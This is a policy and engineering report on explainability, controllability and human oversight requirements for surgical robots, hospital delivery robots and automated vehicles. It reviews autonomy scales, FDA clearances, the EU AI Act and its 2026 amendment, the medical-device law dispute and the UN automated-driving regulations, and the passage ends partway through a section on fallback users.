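# Explainability, Controllability and Human Oversight as Design Requirements for Healthcare and Transport Robots

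## The robots in question and how much they decide for themselves

Robots in hospitals and on roads now make some of the choices that a surgeon, a porter or a driver used to make. Lawmakers, standards bodies and engineers have responded by demanding that people be able to understand what such a machine does (explainability), change what it is doing (controllability) and keep watch over it (human oversight). How hard these demands are to meet depends greatly on how much the machine decides for itself, which can vary widely even among machines with the same name.

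Four machines cover most of the range of autonomy. A surgical robot is a set of mechanical arms that hold instruments inside a patient. In the best-known one, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the instruments copy the movements. A hospital delivery robot is a motorised cabinet that carries drugs, meals and linen along corridors and into lifts. The third machine is a car that drives itself on certain roads while the person behind the wheel does something else. It may issue a transition demand, which is a request for that person to take over. The fourth is a driverless taxi, which has nobody behind the wheel, though staff elsewhere may advise it.

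### From sensing to acting

Robots of this kind repeat a cycle that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) call "sense-think-act" in *Medical robotics*. In the delivery robot, laser scanners and cameras measure the distance to walls, beds and people. Software compares the measurements with a stored map, locates the robot and anything moving nearby, and picks a path. Motors then turn the wheels, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later. The driverless taxi repeats the same cycle, but its "think" step is much harder because its software must also predict what a cyclist or a turning lorry will do next.

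The da Vinci surgical robot makes no decisions of its own. Its instruments reproduce the surgeon's movements exactly, which *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, calls "transparent teleoperation". This let the manufacturer, Intuitive, argue in court that the surgeon is fully responsible unless there is a technical failure. The paper links that approach to the fact that only two of more than 3,000 lawsuits filed against the company up to 2016 reached trial.

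When software makes a robot's decisions, engineers can write it by hand as rules, such as stopping if anything is within a metre of the front bumper. If the robot stops unexpectedly, an investigator can find the rule, check the sensor reading and change the distance. A learned policy replaces the rules with a mathematical function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings directly into actions. The function is written a = π<sub>θ</sub>(o), where o is what the robot observes, a is the action and θ is the network's adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. A training program sets these numbers automatically. In imitation learning, the program adjusts θ until the function reproduces, as closely as it can, what human experts did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, usually in simulation, and the program adjusts θ to favour those that earned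 a higher numerical reward.

Developers want learned policies because they can cope with situations that no engineer could have listed in advance. However, no single number in θ represents "stop for people", so an investigator cannot read the reason for a stop from the parameters. Retraining that removes one fault may change behaviour elsewhere. In a situation unlike its training data, a policy may also produce a bad action with no outward sign of uncertainty, so the person who should take control gets no cue to do so.

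Learning and autonomy are different, though people often confuse them. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) gives the examples of robots that mill bone and lasers that reshape the cornea. In both, the machine cuts while the surgeon supervises, but its autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". Attanasio and colleagues also distinguish automatic systems, which make small, predictable adjustments and fail when conditions change too much, from autonomous ones, which can replan. By that definition, much of what surgeons call autonomy is automatic.

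Learned control of surgical instruments was still confined to the laboratory when Vasey, Lippert and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2022 for *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*. They found 129 studies of AI applications for use during robotic operations, none on human patients. In 116 of them the researchers worked in simulation or on inorganic material, and only four involved live pigs. Later experiments have gone further, including the SRT-H system's work on pig gallbladders outside the body. But *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, still relies on Vasey and colleagues when it reports no human trials of reinforcement learning. Driverless taxis, by contrast, already depend on learned software to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

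### Levels of autonomy

Engineers grade driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5, using a scale from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International. The scale appears in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. A standards catalogue lists a revision dated September 2026, which still runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for medical robots, which had none, modelled on the one for driving. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted it for surgery alone in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, and their version is called Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR).

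| Level | Driving (SAE International) | Medical robots (Yang and colleagues) | Surgical robots (LASR, Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving | The robot only follows the user's commands; includes teleoperation | No robot |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | The robot guides or assists; the human keeps continuous control | The surgeon controls every movement; includes teleoperation |
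| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises | The robot performs a task that a human starts | The robot performs a preprogrammed task that the surgeon selects |
| 3 | The system drives; a person must take over on request | The robot proposes strategies; a human chooses or approves one | The robot proposes plans for this patient and carries out the approved one |
| 4 | The system drives and deals with its own failures, within set conditions | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot selects the best plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves |
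| 5 | The system drives wherever a human could | The robot performs an entire operation with no human | The robot plans and operates without prior approval |

The surgical levels differ in which of four functions the robot takes over: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) takes these functions from an international technical report on medical equipment. At LASR Level 1, the surgeon does all four with some help. At Level 2 the robot takes over execution, at Level 3 it also generates the options, and at Level 4 it selects among them.

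Unlike the surgical scale, the driving scale is based on who deals with trouble once the journey has begun, so the same level number can describe a different human role in each field. Both scales call Level 3 "conditional", but the person in a Level 3 car matters most at the end, when the system can no longer cope and issues a transition demand, while the surgeon beside a Level 3 robot matters most at the start, when there is a plan to approve or revise. LASR places a robot that asks for help in mid-operation at Level 4, where a driving system has to manage without such help. A surgeon also supervises a Level 4 surgical robot throughout the operation, whereas a Level 4 taxi needs no one to watch it.

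The surgical scales also differ from each other, so a robot's level number means little unless the scale is named. Teleoperated robots such as the da Vinci are Level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale but Level 1 on LASR. That is why *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* finds most robots at Level 1, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, places most commercial systems at Level 0. Bone-milling robots are Level 3 on LASR but Level 4 according to Gumbs and colleagues, who consider even the cardiac pacemaker a Level 5 device "in all but name".

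The hospital delivery robot does not clearly fit any of these scales. J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads, and LASR covers surgery. The scale from Yang and colleagues could be extended to include delivery robots, but its examples are surgical robots and powered limbs. The delivery robot most resembles a slow Level 4 vehicle in function, because it travels unaccompanied inside a building it has mapped.

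### Surgical robots on the American market

Lee and colleagues studied how much autonomy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed robots in operating theatres. They downloaded every record since January 2015 from two FDA databases. The 510(k) database covers devices cleared because they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, and the De Novo database covers moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor. They also searched the FDA's device register, and last collected data in December 2023. They screened 37,981 records, read 6,445 documents in full and identified 49 distinct robots.

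Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. None were at Level 4 or 5, and none could be at Level 0 because LASR defines a Level 0 device as not a robot. The three at Level 3 are Think Surgical's TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip replacements; Biobot's Mona Lisa, which proposes and lines up prostate biopsies; and Venus Concept's ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles. The Level 2 robots include AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map.

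At the top of the scale, the review's dates only weakly support the trend it describes towards greater autonomy. The three Level 3 robots were first cleared in 2011, 2011 and 2015, and any growth comes from three Level 2 robots that arrived between 2017 and 2023. The method also has weaknesses. One researcher did the screening, and a robot's LASR level depends on its highest capability, so a robot that automates a single step counts as Level 2 even if the surgeon does everything else by hand. The count excludes robots that need no incision, such as those for radiotherapy.

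Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their files, although all three Level 3 robots did. Two makers reported machine learning to the FDA, while three others advertised it on their websites but did not mention it in their FDA summaries. A hospital that relied on the public summaries would not have known that those three products were marketed as using machine learning.

Newly cleared robots have some learned functions but are not much higher on the autonomy scale. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro. Its machine-learning software tracks the surgical instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one in the centre of the picture. Maestro is probably at Level 2 on the LASR scale, where Lee and colleagues put the Senhance robot, which also has automated camera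 control. Johnson & Johnson's Ottava is another robot that a surgeon controls from a console. The FDA granted it De Novo authorisation in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson's robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026).

The FDA has not settled how to treat the upper levels. It published draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026, but the draft leaves out autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the room, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, a commentary by the insurer Medmarc. The agency held a workshop on both types in December 2026, and terminology was one of the topics.

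### Limits, failures and trust

An autonomy level defines which tasks the robot does and which a person does, but not where or when. Engineers specify that in the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, up to a certain speed, in rain but not in snow. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) gives manufacturers a shared vocabulary for describing these domains. Surgery has no settled counterpart. Yang and colleagues observe that the range of tasks, environments and risks is practically limitless for medical robots, unlike for cars. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, calls for each automated surgical function to have a stated operating domain, a handover plan and override rights.

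A robot that leaves its domain or breaks down needs a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold without unreasonable risk. For vehicles, the term is minimal risk condition. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) follows SAE in defining it as a condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A taxi that pulls into a parking bay qualifies, but it is much less clear whether one that stops in the fast lane of a motorway should count. A commentary published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. A safe state is even harder to identify in surgery, where freezing the robot's arms may be safe at one moment and dangerous at the next, if the patient is bleeding and an instrument is in the way.

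A developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the taxi, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on those streets at those speeds. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it can still reach a safe state after a sensor fails, each with test results attached. A critic can then challenge a specific step in the argument.

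People are also part of the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as when a urologist approves a biopsy robot's proposed needle plan without comparing it with the scan. Agler lists this among the risks of autonomous medical devices, along with its opposite, automation rejection, in which users distrust or refuse a function that would have helped. Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches how reliable the system really is. For example, a nurse who knows that the delivery robot nearly always brings the linen but often gets stuck at one lift will let it deliver the linen but carry an urgent drug by hand.

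### The three requirements

Explainability means that a given person can learn why the robot did or will do something, in terms they can use. Controllability means that a person or another system can change the robot's state in time and without unacceptable effort or expense. Human oversight means that named people monitor the robot, judge its behaviour and can intervene.

Suppose a delivery robot stops and blocks the doorway of a ward just as a team with a resuscitation trolley needs to get through. Its screen correctly shows that it has mistaken a swinging curtain for a person, so everyone present knows why it stopped. The robot is explainable, but it is not controllable, because its brakes have locked and there is no release, and it has no human oversight, because nobody is assigned to watch it.

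If the robot has a brake release instead of the informative screen, a nurse can push it aside in two seconds, which makes it controllable. But the log holds only a fault code that no one on the ward can interpret, and since no one is assigned to follow up, the robot may well block the same doorway tomorrow.

In a third version, a designated technician in the basement monitors the whole fleet, sees at once that the robot is standing in a bad place, and has the authority and the key to move it, but needs six minutes to walk there. The robot is under human oversight, but it gives no reason for the stop and nobody can move it in time. Oversight is most strained in this version, because a supervisor who cannot find out why a machine acted or quickly change its state can do little except watch.

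## What the law requires of medical and care robots

European law classes a surgical robot as a medical device and a hospital robot that carries linen as machinery. Since July 2026, this classification has determined whether the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law on AI from 2024, binds the maker directly or only through rules that officials still have to write. In the United States, the FDA reviews surgical robots under general device law but has no authority over linen robots.

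The AI Act's main duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Most of the duties concerning explanation, control and oversight are in Articles 13 and 14.

### Information for the hospital (Article 13)

The provider of a high-risk system, normally its manufacturer, must design it so that the deployer, here the hospital, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, and known risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people and specify the input data. For a robot that plans prostate biopsies, the manufacturer might have to state how accurately the software traces the gland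 on a scan and whether it does worse in patients who have had earlier surgery.

Further clauses cover any changes to the system that the maker specified in advance at the first assessment, the oversight measures under Article 14, maintenance and software updates, and how to collect and read the robot's logs.

Nearly all of this is transparency, meaning general disclosure about the system. Only two clauses come close to requiring explanation. One covers the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and the other covers information that helps the hospital interpret that output. Both begin with "where applicable", so a maker whose robot can display its reasons must describe that function, but neither clause requires a maker to build one. A strict regulator could argue from the article's opening paragraph that a surgeon cannot interpret an output without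 knowing anything about the reasons for it. It is unclear how far that argument would go, partly because the wording suits a risk score better than a robot's movements, which make up much of its output and may be over before anyone has interpreted them.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Surgical robots count as high-risk under Annex I instead, so a patient could not rely on Article 86 to find out why a robot cut where it did.

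### Human oversight (Article 14)

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The maker can build them into the robot, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

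Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. On a bone-milling robot, a display of planned against actual cutting depth would help.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. As in Article 13, the maker does not clearly have to supply such a tool.
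- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. A urologist can reject a needle plan, but nobody can reverse a cut, so once a robot is moving the next clause matters more.
- (e) Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Since freezing a surgical robot's arms can itself be dangerous, a simple button may not be enough.

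Clause (b) concerns automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, concludes that the duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism seems fair for surgery. A manufacturer can put a warning in the manual and on the screen, but the hospital decides how many operations a surgeon supervises in a day, which affects how tired the surgeon is by the last one.

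Neither article requires an explanation of each decision or human approval of each action. The rule that two people must verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification. Article 14 also sets no time limit for a stop to take effect and no maximum distance between the overseer and the machine. An overseer who needs six minutes to reach a robot would not obviously breach Article 14, although a regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective". This report later covers the evidence on whether people can do what Article 14 expects of them.

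### How a surgical robot becomes high-risk

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), in force since 2017, sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves. For class IIa and above, a notified body (an independent testing organisation designated by national authorities) must check the device or its maker's quality system. A powered robot that moves instruments inside a patient normally falls into class IIa or higher.

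Article 6(1) of the AI Act builds on this classification. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. The MDR is one of those laws.
2. The law in question requires a third party to assess the product.

A surgical robot with learned software that guides its instruments would meet both. But the robot must contain an AI system, which the Act defines as a system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The da Vinci copies a surgeon's hand movements, which hardly seems to qualify. Bone-milling robots that follow a program rather than a learned policy are harder to classify. The Act now has a list of technology codes for notified bodies, which includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation, so software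 that calculates a cutting plan could count as AI even if it uses no machine learning.

This test does not depend on a robot's level of autonomy. A robot at Level 1 of the surgical scale could be high-risk because it uses a learned function to warn of nearby blood vessels, while a Level 3 milling robot might fall outside the Act if its software only follows fixed rules.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) before these duties took effect. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's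 *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than under the original Act. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

Robots already on sale before 2 August 2028 are exempt for longer. Once a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot launched in July 2028 could remain on sale for years without complying with Article 14. Frequent software updates would shorten that period for some makers, who might delay improvements to keep the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August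 2030 regardless, but it is unclear whether this covers publicly run hospitals.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control does not count.

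The change probably exempts few functions that act during an operation. Learned camera control like Maestro's would probably still be a safety component, even though it may look like user assistance, because the patient could be harmed if the camera swung away while the surgeon was clamping an artery. A program that only predicts when the robot needs new drapes would not be a safety component.

### Delivery and care robots

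The maker's stated purpose decides whether a care robot is a medical device. The MDR covers products meant to treat disease or compensate for a disability, so an arm that feeds a paralysed person may well qualify, but a robot that keeps residents company or carries their laundry does not. Most companion and laundry-carrying robots come under the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is replacing an older directive.

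Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two lists, Sections A and B. Makers of products under Section A must meet both the Act and the product law. For products under Section B, which includes the laws on cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and its requirements apply to makers only once the EU writes them into the sector's own rules. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

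Delivery robots are still due to face AI requirements. The European Commission must add rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and must also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The stated aim is a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. However, nobody can yet design a robot to the exact wording, and if the Commission is late, the amendment does not make the Act apply directly again.

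Annex III of the Machinery Regulation already requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to communicate to operators, where relevant, what they are going to do and why. This comes closer to requiring an explanation than anything in Article 13, although it is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network whose parameters the maker has frozen before sale. For machines that travel on their own, the regulation also provides for a remote supervisor, who receives alerts and can stop the machine or move it to a safe position. A hospital robot that blocks a doorway and can only be freed by hand looks hard to reconcile with this provision.

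The regulation requires a third-party check when a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as a learned detector that makes a delivery robot brake for people. If a conventional laser scanner with fixed rules controls the braking and learned software only chooses the route, the maker can often do its own assessment. That robot would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act either, because it would not meet the Act's second condition. Makers therefore have a reason not to use learned software for braking.

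### The dispute over medical devices

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the revision would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. Medical devices would follow machinery into Section B, so Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply directly to surgical robots.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that Parliament approved changes to the AI amendment by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026. Its position would have moved every Section A law to Section B. A negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) reported "no support in the Council" for such a radical change, and the final deal moved only the machinery law.

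Manufacturers argue that two parallel regimes duplicate work. MedTech Europe, their trade association, wants AI requirements to operate through device law, and after the deal it called the MDR revision "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. The burden matters for patients too. The Commission justifies the revision partly by pointing to shortages and withdrawals of devices under the current MDR. About 90% of European medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, according to the Commission.

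Opponents fear that removing the duplication will also remove safety requirements. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned against a "Sektor-Exit" of medical devices from the AI Act. Its members sell the kind of testing it defends, so it has an interest in the outcome. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the non-profit Health Action International, argues that people will take up medical AI only if they trust it to be safe and reliable.

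The complaint about duplication is only partly convincing. The Act already lets makers fold AI risks into their existing risk and quality systems, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so a maker faces one larger assessment rather than two. Regulation 2026/1744 offers further relief by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where makers can skip particular AI duties because device law protects people equally well. The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14, among others. The MDR requires makers to reduce user error and supply instructions, which overlaps with much of Article 13, but it overlaps less with Article 14 because it has no general clause on human oversight of AI.

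A move to Section B would do little harm if equivalent rules took effect on the same day, as lawmakers have required for machinery. The Commission's proposal gives it powers to set AI requirements for devices, and some member states want to add to them, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). But having these powers does not oblige the Commission to use them by a deadline. If it did not use them in time, surgical robots could temporarily be covered by neither set of AI rules.

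The proposal is not yet law. By June 2026 several member states supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, although the Council had refused the wider change two months earlier. The Council reached a political agreement on the revision on 8 December 2026 (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the same day, the TÜV-Verband criticises the Council's position for lowering AI safety requirements and reducing independent checks. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and in June Parliament was planning a full vote for early 2027. The two institutions must then agree on a common version, and until they do, surgical robots remain directly under the Act.

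### The missing standards

Phrases such as "effectively overseen" and "sufficiently transparent" give engineers little practical guidance. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a maker who follows a standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to conform with the legal requirements that standard covers. Without a listed standard, each maker has to build its own case for conformity and persuade its notified body to accept it.

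Standards on human oversight were still being developed when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) was published, and in July 2026 lawmakers still cited late standards as a reason for delay. The amendment also tells the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together. Machinery makers can use the AI Act's standards until machinery-specific ones exist. The section on testing covers how standards are turned into test procedures.

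### The position in the United States

The FDA has no equivalent of Articles 13 and 14. It judges whether a device is safe and effective for a stated use. Explanation, control and oversight matter insofar as they affect that judgement.

Most surgical robots reach the market through the 510(k) or De Novo route, while the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The route influences how much the FDA can require. Under 510(k), if the older robot used for comparison did not explain its actions, the new one is unlikely to have to. A De Novo authorisation comes with special controls, such as particular tests or warnings, which also apply to later devices of the same type. The FDA could use these controls to require an override function in a new type of autonomous robot.

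Human-factors testing is the closest American equivalent to a check on human oversight. The FDA's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends that makers identify critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user performed them wrongly or not at all, and then observe at least 15 people from each user group attempting them in realistic conditions. If stopping the robot is a critical task, surgeons have to show that they can do it. Article 14 contains nothing this specific, but the FDA's guidance is not binding, and a maker can propose another method.

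In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. These guiding principles encourage makers to tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic when available. They are not binding, so makers can still omit any mention of machine learning from their public FDA summaries, as some robot makers have done.

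American law rewards explanation in one area. Software that advises health professionals is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, so a surgical robot that steers by camera could not qualify.

Since December 2022, Congress has also allowed makers of learned software to submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the intended changes, how the maker will implement and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can retrain the software within those limits without a new application. In the EU, Article 13 similarly requires the instructions to list predetermined changes. Surgeons need that information because an update could alter behaviour they have learned to expect.

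| | EU AI Act: surgical robots, from August 2028 | EU Machinery Regulation: delivery and care robots that are not medical devices | FDA: surgical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Instructions must help the hospital interpret output and describe any explanation function | Where relevant, "self-evolving" machines must communicate what they will do and why | Non-binding principles encourage makers to share the device's logic when available |
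| Control | People must be able to override the output and halt the robot in a safe state | Emergency stop; a remote supervisor can stop a self-driving machine or move it to a safe position | No general AI rule; special controls for some device types, and user tests of critical tasks |
| Oversight | The maker designs for it; the hospital assigns competent people | Remote supervision of mobile machines now; rules reflecting Article 14 due by August 2028 | No separate duty; the authorised use and instructions shape the surgeon's role |

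None of these regimes gives a general figure for how quickly a person must be able to take control. Vehicle law is more specific because a driver has limited time to take over a car at motorway speed.

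## What the law requires of automated vehicles and delivery robots

Driverless taxis rely on learned software far more than today's surgical robots do, yet the AI Act's duties on explanation and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) do not bind their makers directly. EU laws on motor vehicles are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, where machinery was added in 2026. For vehicles, the Act mainly requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. The original Act set no deadline for this, and the Commission can still decide that a requirement is a poor fit for cars. Lawmakers chose this approach because they did not want to interfere with the existing approval system for vehicles.

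Under that system, called type approval, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the European Commission amended in March 2026, sets the technical rules for vehicles that need no driver. The United States has no such approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if they do not.

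Traffic law, which is separate from vehicle law, has long assumed that every moving vehicle has a driver. Many countries base their traffic law on UN conventions of 1949 and 1968. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, a newer article of the 1968 convention treats the driver requirement as met while an automated system drives in compliance with the rules, without declaring the system to be the driver.

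### Two UN instruments and their dates

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as non-binding templates.

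Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members of the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified them on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to do so. The regulation will not take effect in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not yet apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after adoption, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated it, but that date is wrong for Regulation No. 185.

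The GTR has existed since the vote on 24 June 2026, but it has no date on which it starts to bind manufacturers. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and a country that cannot do so tells the forum why. *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (Vorano, 2026) reports that Canada will have to write domestic rules within the next few years. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly" will not copy the text into its regulations.

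### What the manufacturer must prove

Both instruments apply to systems at Level 3 and above, which do all the driving within a stated operational design domain. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors inspect this system periodically. The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and have the case independently reviewed.

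A manufacturer seeking approval for an automated taxi that works in one city would have to describe the streets, speeds, weather and traffic in which the taxi can drive, known as its operational design domain. It would also have to list the hazards the taxi might meet there and support each safety claim with results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must also show that the simulator is credible and state the simulator's limits. The authority can then run its own tests. Draft guidance catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents, would allow these tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it.

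The general standard requires the system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but sets no score for it to reach. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

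The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade association of American carmakers, supported adopting the GTR but objected that nobody can yet measure the competent driver to whom the system must be compared. It also criticised the flat rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions, and the lack of guidance on how many test scenarios are enough. It would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, at least until researchers develop better measures.

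The Alliance has identified a real problem, although it represents companies that would pay for compliance and "unreasonable risk" is hardly easier to measure than "competent and careful". Two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement a country that would have refused approval may have to accept another's. A guidance document is meant to reduce such differences, but the forum will not vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation No. 185 should already have been in force for several weeks by then.

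### Monitoring and recorded data

After approval, the manufacturer must still monitor its vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. The Alliance considered the draft's reporting thresholds too broad. One threshold was whether someone needed medical attention, which the Alliance said could include a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy.

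Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system for automated driving. A late amendment to the GTR requires the system to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer must protect the records against tampering, make them retrievable in standard formats and supply the information needed to interpret them. National law determines who may see the records.

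Some national and state laws impose their own recording duties. California requires an automated vehicle to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer to keep that data for three years. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data on events such as near-collisions and malfunctions, including the vehicle's position, its speed and any manoeuvres that a remote supervisor approved.

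These records can show that a taxi detected a cyclist and braked late, but not necessarily why its learned policy braked late. Still, an investigator who has them is better able to explain a failure than a hospital technician who has only a fault code.

### The person behind the wheel

The UN instruments distinguish systems that need a fallback user from those that do not. A fallback user is a person in the vehicle who takes over when the system signals, as in a Level 3 car. The car must continuously check that this person is awake and correctly seated. The Alliance supports the principle but points out that eyewear and poor lighting can interfere with the cameras, and that some US states restrict the collection of biometric data.

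Before the system finishes deactivating and hands over control, the user must be in position, able to drive and touching the steering control. The user must also be looking at the relevant area, which proposed guidance defines as zones such as the windscreen, windows and mirrors. While the system drives, the manufacturer must guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls. A passenger who grabs the wheel might therefore have no effect. This form of control differs from the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act because it protects the vehicle from a person who is not ready to drive, as well as people from the vehicle.

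If the fallback user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state, which the new texts call a "mitigated risk condition". The GTR sets few numerical limits and no fixed handover time, but an older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, does set one.

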